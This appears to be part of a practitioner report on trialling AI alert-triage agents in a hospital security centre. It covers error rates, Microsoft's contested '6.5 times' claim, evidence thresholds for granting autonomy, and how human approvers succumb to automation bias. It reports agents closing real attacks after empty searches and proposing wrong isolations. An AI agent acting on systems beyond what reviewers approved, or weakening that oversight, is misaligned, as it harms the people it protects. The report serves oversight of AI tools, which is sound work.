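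The invented hospital's AI has the same weakness. It flags 9 of the 10 real threats and closes 970 of the 990 false alarms, so it is right about 979 of 1,000 alerts, or 97.9 per cent. But it misses one real threat, and only 9 of its 29 flags are real threats. A tool that closed every alert unread would score 99 per cent.

A buyer should ask for two rates instead:

- Missed-threat rate: the number of missed threats divided by the number of real threats. The hospital's is 1 in 10, or 10 per cent. Researchers call this the false-negative rate.
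- Precision: the number of flags that are real threats divided by the number of flags. The hospital's is 9 in 29, or 31 per cent, which is the value of p in the break-even rule.

The buyer needs both measures, because an AI can miss nothing by flagging every alert, or have perfect precision by flagging only the most blatant attack. Some vendors may report the share of closed alerts that were harmless. At the hospital that is 970 of 971, or 99.9 per cent, but the tool that closes every alert still scores 99 per cent.

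Precision also depends on the share of real threats in the test. If the hospital's AI still missed 10 per cent of real threats and flagged 2 per cent of false alarms, but 600 of the 1,000 alerts were real, it would flag 540 real threats and about 8 false alarms. Its precision would rise from 31 to 98.5 per cent without any improvement in the AI. The buyer should therefore ask for the raw counts behind both rates.

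### Microsoft's "6.5 times" and "550%"

Microsoft's *Agents built into your workflow*, a November 2025 announcement, claims that analysts detected malicious emails "up to 550% faster" with its phishing triage agent in simulated scenarios. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), a March post on Microsoft's Defender blog, claims that the agent "identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone". Both figures describe the same result, since 6.5 times as many is 550 per cent more.

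The announcement's footnote leads to a trial by a Microsoft researcher, Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Random assignment makes its design stronger than most in this field. Bono recruited 167 outside security analysts and gave each a queue of 25 emails to classify. The emails came from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, 11 of which were malicious. One group worked without AI, a second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a third worked through the queue in the agent's order without knowing that an AI had sorted it.

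The 6.5 figure measures a gain in speed, which the blog post wrongly presents as a gain in detection. It is the number of malicious emails correctly identified per minute of analysts' time with the agent, divided by the number without it. The calculation assumes that analysts read only the emails the agent calls malicious, while the agent closes the rest, as it does in the product. Analysts without AI caught 79 per cent of the malicious emails, so no tool could have found 6.5 times as many.

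Bono attributes 83 per cent of the improvement to removing non-malicious emails from the queue, and only 17 per cent to the agent's verdicts and explanations. With 11 malicious emails among 93, an analyst who reads everything opens more than eight emails for each malicious one.

Removing them is safe only if the agent rarely closes a malicious email. It made no mistakes on these 93, but in Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples, its precision and recall (the share of malicious emails it catches) were both about 80 per cent. At that recall, it would close one in five malicious emails without anyone reading them.

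Bono also calculated the gain for an agent with 80 per cent precision and recall and a queue in which 20 per cent of emails are malicious. It fell from 6.5 times to 3.1. With that less accurate agent and the original share of malicious emails, analysts and agent together caught 70 per cent of the malicious emails, against 79 per cent for analysts alone, a difference that could be due to chance. For a buyer, 3.1 is a better planning figure than 6.5, and it applies only to emails that users report. In its March post, Microsoft cites the phishing result while extending the agent to identity and cloud alerts, but gives no results for those alerts.

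### What other tests have found

Researchers published several tests of language-model triage in 2026. Their results differ enormously:

| Test | Alerts or cases (real threats) | Real threats missed | False alarms flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bono: Microsoft's agent alone | 93 (11) | 0% | 0% |
| Begimher and colleagues: Amazon's agent | 794 (475) | 2.9% | 26.6% |
| Jajodia and colleagues: GPT-5, one test set | 35 (5) | 20% | 0% |
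| *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*: best of five common designs | 1,247 (225) | 40.4% | 0.1% |
| The same test: the researchers' own design | 1,247 (225) | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Canale: language model in a simulated company | Several simulations | 31–44% | 10% |

Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, tested their employer's agent, so the result comes from a vendor, but they published the counts. They took 129 patterns from Amazon Web Services' incident records and replayed variations of them in cloud systems built for the test. The agent missed 14 of 475 real threats and wrongly flagged 85 of 319 false alarms. Its precision was 84 per cent, on a test in which 60 per cent of cases were real. With the same error rates at the hospital, it would flag about 270 alerts a day, fewer than 10 of them real, for a precision of under 4 per cent.

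*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), a study from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, compared 11 language models. On one set of 35 alerts, GPT-5 classified 34 correctly, or 97.1 per cent. Its one error was to miss one of the five real threats, which gave it a missed-threat rate of 20 per cent. Five threats are far too few to establish a rate, but the example shows that a model can have high overall accuracy and still do poorly on attacks.

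*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* gives the clearest account of why agents miss threats. The researchers ran five common agent designs on GPT-4.1, and the best missed 91 of 225 attack alerts despite an overall accuracy of about 93 per cent. The main warning sign was an empty search. One design closed 98.6 per cent of the attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one search returned records. An empty search can mean that the agent looked in the wrong place, but these agents often took it as evidence that the activity was harmless.

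AIDA, the researchers' own design, closes an alert only after finding positive evidence that it is harmless or completing a sufficiently full investigation. Separate agents challenge the first verdict and make the final decision. AIDA missed only 7 of the 225 alerts, but 220 of them came from two kinds of website scanning. Of the other five, it missed all three service scans and one of the two cases in which an intruder gained higher privileges on a machine. A hospital would worry far more about an intruder gaining those privileges than about someone scanning its website.

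In the single-author preprint *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's network using Google's published descriptions of its systems. The language model removed 90 per cent of the false alarms that reached it, but also 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks. Canale counts an attack as lost only if no alert about it survives. This is more useful than counting lost alerts, since one intrusion can raise several.

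Canale then put a fixed rule in front of the model to send the riskiest alerts straight to people. In the complete system, 80 per cent of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The system found 61 per cent of all attacks and raised 5.8 false alarms a day. It found only 17 per cent of attacks of the types that Canale had kept out of the tuning.

The hospital can't adopt a rate from these results, because the rate depends on the mix of attacks, the available evidence and the agent's design. Public data can't fully replace a local test either. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists Microsoft's GUIDE, with 1.6 million alerts, as the largest public collection in its inventory, but notes that GUIDE lacks the context of the investigations. The hospital has that context for its own alerts.

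### Running the trial

The trial should begin in shadow mode, in which the system records the AI's verdicts and proposed actions but doesn't act on them. Staff handle alerts as before. Because the AI's mistakes do no harm at this stage, the hospital can include the laboratory server in the trial. It can also test the AI on old alerts whose outcomes it knows.

Some products make a shadow trial difficult. Microsoft's triage agent resolves alerts it classifies as false, so it is already acting on alerts once it is switched on. The nearest equivalent to a shadow trial is to enable the agent for one type of alert and have someone read everything it closes. Its performance tab shows daily activity, time to triage and capacity used, but Microsoft lists no error rate there, so the hospital has to count the errors itself.

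For each alert, the log should contain:

- the rule that raised the alert, the machine and the time;
- the AI's verdict, its stated confidence and the action it proposed;
- each search it ran, and whether the search returned records, returned nothing or failed;
- the versions of the product and model, and the settings in force;
- the staff's own verdict and how long they took to reach it;
- the final verdict, with the date and evidence for any later change.

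Reviewers should decide the correct verdict for each alert before they see the AI's, because analysts in Bono's trial who saw the verdicts missed more of the agent's planted mistakes. A second person should check the reviewers' decisions. Begimher and colleagues had one engineer label each case and another review it, and the engineers agreed on 94.2 per cent of triage decisions. Because trained engineers sometimes disagree, an AI's agreement with a single team is an imperfect measure of its accuracy. The hospital should log alerts that nobody can settle as "unknown" and calculate its rates both with and without them.

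Staff can manage to check the 29 alerts flagged each day, but the missed threats are among the other 971. If staff check only the flagged alerts, the missed-threat rate will always appear to be zero. Reading 50 randomly chosen closed alerts a day as well would take about four hours, at CrowdStrike's figure of five minutes each. If each day's 971 included one real threat, staff would find a missed one about every 19 days. Limiting the trial to a few detections and reading every alert they raise is more practical. The labels should stay open to revision for at least a month, since some intrusions are discovered weeks later.

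A week without attacks is little evidence that the AI catches threats, because even a tool that closed every alert would miss nothing that week. The hospital gets 10 real threats a day, but most may be routine malware, and months could pass without an attack on a server.

The hospital should therefore plant some attacks. A tester can replay past incidents on spare machines or run harmless versions of known attacks. These should include some that the vendor has not used in its demonstrations, because the result on unfamiliar attacks in Canale's simulation was poor. Planted attacks help measure the missed-threat rate, but the hospital should leave them out of its precision figure, because adding real threats to the queue makes precision look better.

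In the next stage, approval, the AI proposes actions on live systems and a person decides on each one. This tests things that shadow mode can't, such as whether isolation works on an old scanner console and how long it takes to reconnect one. The hospital should score the proposed action separately from the verdict. *OpenSec* (2026) warns that a model could classify 94 per cent of alerts correctly and still try to contain 97 per cent of them. Reviewers make mistakes too, so someone should check approved actions afterwards.

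The last stage allows automatic action for only one detection, one kind of action and one group of machines, with a cap on the number of actions and someone on hand to reverse mistakes. Staff still review every action. Aaron Bugal, a security executive at Sophos, told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing the AI's completed decisions. He has relevant experience, since Sophos's managed service closes more than half of its cases autonomously, but Sophos also sells that service. His advice is incomplete because an AI might perform four isolations or four thousand in 180 days.

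Letting the AI close alerts and letting it act on them need separate decisions, because an AI can be fit for one job and unfit for the other. The hospital needs evidence about missed threats before it lets the AI close alerts that no person has read, and evidence about wrong actions before it lets the AI isolate computers.

### How much evidence a promotion needs

Suppose the AI has proposed n isolations, and staff have found every one of them correct. If its true error rate is r, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent limit is the error rate at which a clean record would happen only one time in 20:

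(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 isolations, r is 13.9 per cent, so an AI with a clean record of that length could still be getting about one isolation in seven wrong. For 300 isolations, r is 1 per cent. For longer records, r is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

Errors don't have to end the trial, but they make it longer. The following table shows how many cases the hospital needs to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is no higher than a chosen limit:

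| Highest acceptable error rate | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The same arithmetic applies to perfect scores in published tests. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* reported that its agent made no mistakes on six alerts, but only four were real threats, so the true missed-threat rate could be as high as 53 per cent. Microsoft's agent caught all 11 malicious emails in Bono's pool. Its true missed-threat rate could still be as high as 24 per cent, which is consistent with the 20 per cent Microsoft measured internally. In Canale's complete system, the model missed none of the 25 attacks that reached it, so its true rate could be as high as 11 per cent. It then missed four attacks when Canale ran the system on three new simulations.

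The acceptable error rate depends on the action. For the laboratory server, the break-even rule allows up to 16.7 per cent of isolations to be wrong, and 17 correct ones in a row are enough to show that the AI meets that limit. For an office workstation, the rule allows so many mistakes that how quickly the help desk can reverse them matters more than the error rate. If a mistake would be very hard to undo, 1 per cent is a more sensible limit, and it is reasonable to test about 300 cases to show that the AI meets it.

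When testing for missed threats, only real threats count towards the total. The hospital gets 299 of them in about 30 days, but staff would have to read 30,000 alerts to be sure of finding them all. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours. A limit of 10 per cent on missed threats needs 29 real threats, or about 240 hours. Testing with planted attacks takes much less work, but it measures the AI only on the kinds of attack the tester thought of.

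The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Just as the faulty update that isolates 300 laptops counts as one mistake, 300 correct isolations during one outbreak are not 300 separate tests. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, a single detection rule produced 187 of the 225 attack alerts. The hospital should count separate causes as well as actions, and treat a long record from one rule as evidence only about that rule.

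### Clean quarters and quick promotions

A common rule is to raise the AI's level after a quarter without mistakes, as in Zeltser's sample entry for isolating computers. A quarter is a convenient interval for a review, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many isolations the AI performed in that time. The true error rate could still be 63 per cent after three correct isolations, and 14 per cent after 20.

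A bad system can also pass a test by luck. An AI that gets one isolation in ten wrong has a 59 per cent chance of making no errors in a quarter when it isolates only five computers. If the hospital repeats the test every quarter and promotes the AI after the first one without errors, the AI has a 97 per cent chance of promotion within a year. The hospital should therefore keep a running total that includes errors from earlier quarters.

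Counting errors without counting actions can also be unfair to busy teams. A team whose AI made two mistakes in 600 isolations has good evidence of an error rate of about 1 per cent or less, but Zeltser's sample rule would still require approval because of those two mistakes. A small team could raise its AI's level after three correct isolations, with almost no evidence that it is reliable. Zeltser offers the rule as an illustration, and a customer can fix it by adding a minimum number of cases.

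Darktrace's statement that many organisations switch from Human Confirmation to fully autonomous mode "within weeks" raises the same difficulty. Darktrace doesn't say how many actions those customers reviewed first or how many were wrong. In three weeks, a customer would need about three correct proposals a day to reach the 59 cases required for a 5 per cent limit, and 14 a day to reach the 299 required for a 1 per cent limit. A large network might produce that many, but the hospital's scanner consoles certainly wouldn't.

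Even so, a few weeks of testing may be enough for Darktrace's mildest responses. Wrongly blocking one type of connection usually does less harm than cutting a device off, so the customer can accept a higher error rate and needs fewer cases. The hospital could also let the AI act without confirmation on office laptops during working hours and keep confirmation for everything else.

A better promotion rule gives the numbers in advance. For example, the hospital could allow automatic isolation of outpatient workstations after a particular detection if:

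1. the AI has proposed at least 59 isolations with none wrong, or at least 93 with one wrong;
2. those isolations came from at least ten separate causes;
3. a person who had not seen the AI's verdict labelled each alert, and a second person checked the label;
4. the help desk has reversed a test isolation within 15 minutes, by day and by night;
5. the model and settings have not changed since the count began.

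The ten causes and 15 minutes are matters of judgment, and another hospital could reasonably choose others. If the detection fires only 20 times a quarter, collecting 59 cases will take about nine months. The hospital can shorten that by running old alerts through the same version of the AI, or it can keep approving each isolation, which is not much work at 20 a quarter.

The fifth condition matters because a new model can behave very differently in the same product. The AIDA researchers tested their design with several models on 54 attack alerts. It caught 50 with Qwen3.5 9B but only 5 with Llama 3.1 8B. Further training can also do harm. In all six of Canale's training runs, reinforcement learning (training by reward) increased the share of alerts about unfamiliar attacks that a small triage model closed, from 36 per cent to between 43 and 86 per cent.

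Customers can also change the AI. Microsoft's agent can turn analysts' feedback on email alerts into lessons that influence later verdicts. During a trial, the hospital should save such feedback without teaching it to the agent, or start a new count after each lesson. It should also keep the labelled alerts from the trial and rerun them whenever the vendor changes the model, before the new version acts without approval.

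## Making human approval an effective check

The trial estimates how often the hospital's AI is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the person approving the AI's actions would notice. Approval catches an error only if the reviewer knows, or can find out, something the AI missed, and has the time and willingness to refuse. A technician who remembers booking a security test for that night needs less than a minute to stop the AI from isolating the radiology workstation. Someone who has only the AI's summary will usually reach the same conclusion as the AI, and approval then only delays the action by ten minutes.

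### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested for both errors in 80 students doing simplified flying tasks on a computer. Half of them had an aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

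The aid gave no warning of six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. For another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of these six instructions on average. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, but the aid made them worse in the cases where they were supposed to catch its mistakes.

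The aid's users generally distrusted it but still failed to check it. They estimated that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found the same pattern with software that warns of mistakes in prescriptions. Correct advice reduced prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent, and incorrect advice increased them by 86.6 per cent. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the effect is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. In a SOC, the equivalent is an alert that the AI has closed.

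Telling reviewers to be sceptical may not help much either, because they also need evidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people given one form of AI assistance adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the right answer only 29 per cent of the time.

Automation bias seems weaker among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks an estimated 8.3 per cent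 of the time, against 18.2 per cent for the general public. Tests on security analysts are therefore a better guide for the hospital than tests on students.

### What happens when security analysts use AI

Bono included such a test in Microsoft's phishing trial. In each analyst's queue, Bono replaced the agent's verdict on one malicious email with a false "not malicious", and its verdict on one harmless email with a false "malicious". Of the analysts who saw the verdicts, 46 per cent missed the malicious email, compared with 17 per cent of those working without AI. The false "malicious" verdict made little difference. Of the analysts who saw it, 54 per cent got the harmless email wrong, compared with 48 per cent of those who didn't, and that gap could be due to chance.

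Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts, and that having them re-read emails the agent has closed brings little benefit. The trial supports narrower versions of both claims. Analysts accepted more than half of the false "malicious" verdicts, though people without AI did almost as badly. The scoring may have contributed, since participants earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one.

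Analysts who hadn't seen the agent's verdict caught 83 per cent of the malicious emails it had closed, so re-reading can work well if the reader doesn't know what the AI decided. But analysts without AI correctly recognised only 65 per cent of ordinary harmless emails, against 86 per cent for those who saw the verdicts. Queue order may also explain part of the difference on closed emails, as analysts with AI always saw the false "not malicious" verdict after the emails that the agent had flagged.

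Error rates like these would remove most of the value of approval for the laboratory server. With a perfect reviewer and the daytime costs in the break-even example, waiting for approval costs $6,207 per flagged alert and automatic isolation costs $68,966. If the reviewer instead makes errors at the rates Bono's analysts did with emails, approving 54 per cent of wrong isolations and refusing 12 per cent of correct ones, waiting costs about $61,300. Judging a server is a different task from judging an email, so the hospital should measure its own reviewers' error rates rather than assume that approval works because a person gives it.

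Analysts can be much more independent in their own workplace. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university SOC. Two doctoral students joined as analysts and built the Companion, an AI assistant that searches the SOC's systems and drafts a report but can't change anything. Six other analysts used it on 108 real tickets between April and July 2026.

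The analysts reused some or all of the Companion's text on 91 per cent of the tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67 per cent. They deleted its recommended action from 34 tickets and never added a stronger one. They often used local knowledge to reach their verdicts. For example, the Companion's assessment was uncertain on 15 tickets about connections through a tunnelling service that can hide an intruder's traffic. The analysts closed these tickets as harmless because students often set up such tunnels on a university network.

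However, Banstola and colleagues' published counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the Companion's "benign" verdicts. Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so the Companion may have been right every time, but the result also fits Bono's finding that analysts agree most readily when the AI finds no threat. The study is also limited because analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion, the SOC's managers offered it only to experienced staff, and the researchers were evaluating their own system.

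Practitioners worry about the same problem. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. In almost all interviews, over-reliance was rated highest of the five risks the researchers presented. One SOC manager described people who come to trust the model, skip a review because it is easier, and then "skip it again and again". A few interviewees admitted they did not always check the model's output. These are opinions and recollections, but they describe a gradual change that a short experiment like Bono's would miss.

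### Tired reviewers and lost skills

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that occurs when people receive more alerts than they can properly examine. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67 per cent of them. AI triage should help by shortening the queue, but a request for approval is also an alert, and at the hospital 20 of the 29 daily requests concern harmless activity.

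Reviewers can also lose attention when the queue is quiet. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control rooms, cites evidence that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. A human on the loop who supervises an AI that rarely errs has much the same job. Bainbridge also found it contradictory to install a machine because it decides better than the operator and then ask the operator to check its decisions.

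People also lose skills they stop using. Bainbridge warned that operators of newly automated plants were relying on what they had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would lack that experience. An analyst told Thurner and colleagues much the same about SOCs, comparing the loss of skill to the decline in map reading. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* adds that people put less effort into thinking of an alternative when a language model gives them a fluent recommendation.

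A field CTO at Splunk is more hopeful in TechRadar's *Trust and judgement* and argues that junior analysts will do higher-level thinking sooner once AI takes over the repetitive work. That may happen, but some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees believed that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. A junior analyst who has never investigated an alert alone is poorly prepared to review an investigation. None of these sources measures how quickly analysts' skills decline, so the hospital has to choose a precaution without knowing the size of the problem.

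Bainbridge's remedy is to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The hospital could have each analyst investigate five alerts per shift without AI, which would take 50 minutes at ten minutes each. If the hospital draws the five from alerts that the AI has closed, the exercise also helps find threats the AI missed.

### The hours that review takes

Suppose that a careful decision on a proposed action takes ten minutes and a quick check of a closed alert takes two.

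| Task | Number a day | Minutes each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on every proposed action | 29 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Check every closed alert | 971 | 2 | 32.4 |
| Check a random 5 per cent of closed alerts | About 49 | 2 | 1.6 |

One analyst can review the AI's proposed actions in a shift. Checking every closed alert would take four analysts eight hours each, every day, and they would be doing most of the work that the hospital bought the AI to avoid. Human approval therefore tends to cover only the proposed actions, so analysts don't see the threats in alerts that the AI wrongly closed.

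The ten-minute figure is plausible. The three analysts who used the Companion most had median times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes per ticket, including interruptions. At those speeds, 29 decisions would take between 3.7 and 10 hours. Requests also arrive in bursts. If an outbreak produced all 29 requests at once, a single reviewer taking ten minutes on each would decide only two in the first 29 minutes, which is CrowdStrike's average time for an intruder to reach a second machine. The last request would wait nearly five hours.

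As with random sampling during the trial, checking 5 per cent of closures would include a missed threat only about once every 20 days, and there is a 21 per cent chance that a month's checks would include none. The reviewer also has to recognise the threat. If reviewers see the AI's verdict and miss 46 per cent of threats, as in Bono's trial, they will find one about every 37 days. If they don't see the verdict and miss 17 per cent, they will find one about every 24 days.

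This is enough to show over several months whether the AI misses many threats, but it is a poor way of catching them. The hospital is more likely to catch them if it reads the riskiest closures first, such as those that followed an empty search. If there were 100 of these a day, and they included 70 per cent of the AI's missed threats, reading them all would take 3.3 hours and the reader would come across a missed threat on seven days in ten. The hospital should still read a small random sample, because the AI may also miss threats for reasons nobody has thought of.

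### What the reviewer should see

If checking a recommendation takes as long as doing the investigation, approval adds work but little safety. The analysts in the university SOC at first distrusted the Companion's written summaries, and one repeated every search by hand. They used the Companion on only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages behind each search, and the analysts used it on 105 tickets over the next nine weeks. The researchers attribute much of this change to the screenshots, which let analysts check the evidence at a glance and attach it to their reports.

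Genuine evidence can still support a wrong conclusion. The Companion's verdict flatly contradicted the analyst's on seven tickets, and it was clearly wrong in one of them. It read a reference to known malware in the alert's background notes and reported the malware as if it were on the computer. It also looked the malware up in a public database, and a screenshot of that page would have been authentic but irrelevant. The screen therefore has to show how the evidence relates to the machine in question.

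For the alert on the radiology workstation, a good approval screen would show:

- the endpoint software's own record of the program reading passwords, with the activity just before and after it;
- what the machine is for, who is using it and whether anyone has booked a test;
- the searches that the AI ran, including those that failed or returned nothing;
- what the isolation would interrupt, and who can reverse it;
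- what will happen if nobody answers, and when.

The AI's written explanation is less useful than these records. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees observed that language models can give sound reasoning even when they are wrong, which may increase trust in a bad answer. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that study, fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or contained errors.

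Too much detail is also a mistake. Zeltser's *Designing Security Products for Humans and AI Agents* warns that users stop paying attention when a product presents every detail behind every decision. It advises vendors to offer the recommended step as the default, with enough context that the user feels confident clicking "OK". That is good advice for routine work, but when the decision is whether to isolate a server, approving and refusing should be equally easy, and neither should be selected in advance.

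A compulsory comment box won't guarantee the reviewer's attention. Bainbridge noted that people can fill in a log without noticing what the numbers are. A question the reviewer can answer only from the evidence, such as which account ran the program, is harder to answer by habit.

The hospital can test two versions of the screen before choosing one. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), 24 analysts and students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four styles of explanation, in an order that varied between participants. The hospital could use the same design with old alerts and its own staff, counting wrong approvals and measuring the time taken.

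### Whether to show the AI's verdict first

Reviewers of closed alerts should keep following the trial's rule of judging each alert before seeing the AI's verdict. This is easy to arrange by removing the verdict and mixing closed alerts with new ones, so that reviewers can't infer the AI's decision from the queue.

Proposed actions are harder to judge independently, because a request to isolate a computer shows that the AI considers it compromised. The product can still show the raw records before the AI's reasoning and confidence, and ask for a decision only after the reviewer has opened those records. The delay may not be worthwhile for low-impact actions, and the AI's verdict helps people dismiss harmless alerts.

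Some designs show the AI's advice only when the AI is confident. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that withholding uncertain advice reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, which are like missed threats in security. If the hospital's AI is unsure about an alert, the system should show that uncertainty on the screen and send the alert to a person, because someone could mistake a blank space for an all-clear.

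The hospital should also preserve any uncertainty stated in the AI's original output. The university's analysts deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty from 26 reports. They may have been right to, but later readers of those reports would not know that the case had been a close call.

### Nights and time-outs

An on-call technician woken at two in the morning knows less about the current situation than someone already at work. Bainbridge described plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. She warned that people who must act immediately can use only minimal information. Approval requests at night should therefore be rare and simple, and offer a limited action where possible.

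Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time staff before holidays and sickness, which is hard to justify for a few decisions a night. A managed-service provider can supply someone who is already awake, but that person won't know about the technician's booked test unless the hospital shares its maintenance calendar. On-call cover is cheaper, but the hospital needs to test whether people answer.

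Every request also needs a time-out, after which the product can let the request lapse, take the action, or page someone else. Letting a request lapse is safe only if delay does little harm, as Defender's pending malware removals showed. When requests on the hospital's approval list time out, the product would isolate the radiology workstation but should page another person about the laboratory server.

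The hospital can use its own records to set the length of the time-out. If on-call technicians answer 95 per cent of pages within 15 minutes, a page still unanswered after that will probably go unanswered until morning, so there is little reason to wait longer. But if most answers took 40 minutes, a 15-minute time-out would override people who were about to respond.

The log should record a time-out as "no decision", even if the action ran. Counting it as an approval would make the reviewers look more active than they were.

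### When two people must approve

Adding a second approver may not prevent errors, because both people can share the same bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation didn't report and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. Training the hospital's approvers may therefore prevent some wrong actions without helping them notice threats that the product misses.

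Two approvers catch more harmful actions than one if they decide independently. If each wrongly approves 10 per cent of harmful actions, both will approve only 1 per cent of them. If the second trusts the first, the rate stays at 10 per cent. Requiring both to agree also makes the hospital wait for two people and blocks more correct actions. If each independently refuses to act on one real threat in ten, 19 per cent of real threats will get no response.

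Two-person approval is therefore best for decisions that affect many machines and can wait an hour. In one SOC that Thurner and colleagues describe, at least two people must approve a new playbook before it is used. The hospital could apply the same rule to raising the AI's autonomy level or excluding machines from protection. For the laboratory server, one approver should be a security analyst and the other someone from the laboratory, since they know different things. A single workstation during an attack needs only one approver.

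Putting a name on each approval is useful for the record but may not make people more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

### Signs that review has become a formality

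No single measure proves that reviewers have stopped checking, because each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly 100 per cent of requests | The AI is nearly always right | Have someone who hasn't seen the decisions judge 20 past requests again |
| Decisions take seconds | The alert is familiar | Check whether reviewers open the evidence; reduce the number of requests |
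| Planted errors pass | The planted case was unrealistic | Discuss the case with the reviewer, change the screen and test again |
| Reviewers make more errors late in a shift | Harder alerts arrived late | Rotate the duty and shorten each turn |
| Reviewers refuse almost everything or let it lapse | The detection is poor | Fix the detection or lower the AI's level |

The approval rate is meaningful only when compared with the AI's precision. At the hospital, 9 of the 29 isolations the AI proposes each day are correct, so a good reviewer should approve about 31 per cent. If reviewers approved 95 per cent, they would approve at least 18 wrong isolations a day. If the AI were right 98 per cent of the time, a 98 per cent approval rate would be normal, and the hospital would have to plant errors to find out whether anyone was checking.

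A planted error is a request the hospital knows is wrong, or a closed alert it knows is a real attack. The product must prevent an approved planted error from affecting a working machine. A handful of planted errors is enough to reveal a serious problem, because a reviewer who misses 46 per cent of them has less than one chance in 20 of catching five in a row. To show that they miss no more than 10 per cent, a reviewer must catch 29 in a row, which takes about seven months at one a week.

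Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The hospital should plant errors only rarely and tell staff that it does so, but not when. It has little need to plant wrong actions, because its AI already proposes 20 a day. Planting missed threats among the closed alerts would be more informative.

The measurements should come from the product's logs because reviewers can be sincerely mistaken about what they checked. The pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tested sometimes remembered seeing confirming evidence that had not been there. The hospital should use the results to improve the screen and the workload before it blames the reviewer, since someone who approves a request in five seconds may have 28 others waiting.

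People can also reject automation that works. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. A hospital whose analysts refuse every request has a similar problem, and more approval steps would make it worse.

### Can people review at machine scale?

Some security executives consider human approval outdated. On a conference panel covered in IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026), Francis deSouza, who leads security products at Google Cloud, called a human in the loop "just too slow" for many defences against attacks by AI agents. Emma Smith, Vodafone's chief information security officer, argued that security teams already rely least on controls that depend on human behaviour. PayPal's security chief, Shaun Khalfan, said his company had given up human-led defence in some high-confidence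 cases. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that enterprises will deploy agents by the thousands, which would multiply the decisions to review.

The hospital's figures support much of this criticism, at least for closed alerts and the fastest attacks, and Smith's argument is consistent with the experiments on automation bias. But DeSouza has security products to sell, and a conclusion about thousands of routine decisions doesn't settle how to handle the few that could shut down a laboratory.

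Others at the same conference were more cautious. Erez Yalon of the security vendor Checkmarx told IT Brew that an organisation not mature enough to expand its staff isn't mature enough to let AI control its security. David Boda of Nationwide Building Society wouldn't let an agent lead his defence today, though he expects this may change. Splunk's field CTO argues in TechRadar that human judgement will shift from working through queues to reviewing decisions and shaping workflows, and that people should be able to interrupt an agent mid-task. Splunk sells such agents, but the proposed division of work is sensible.

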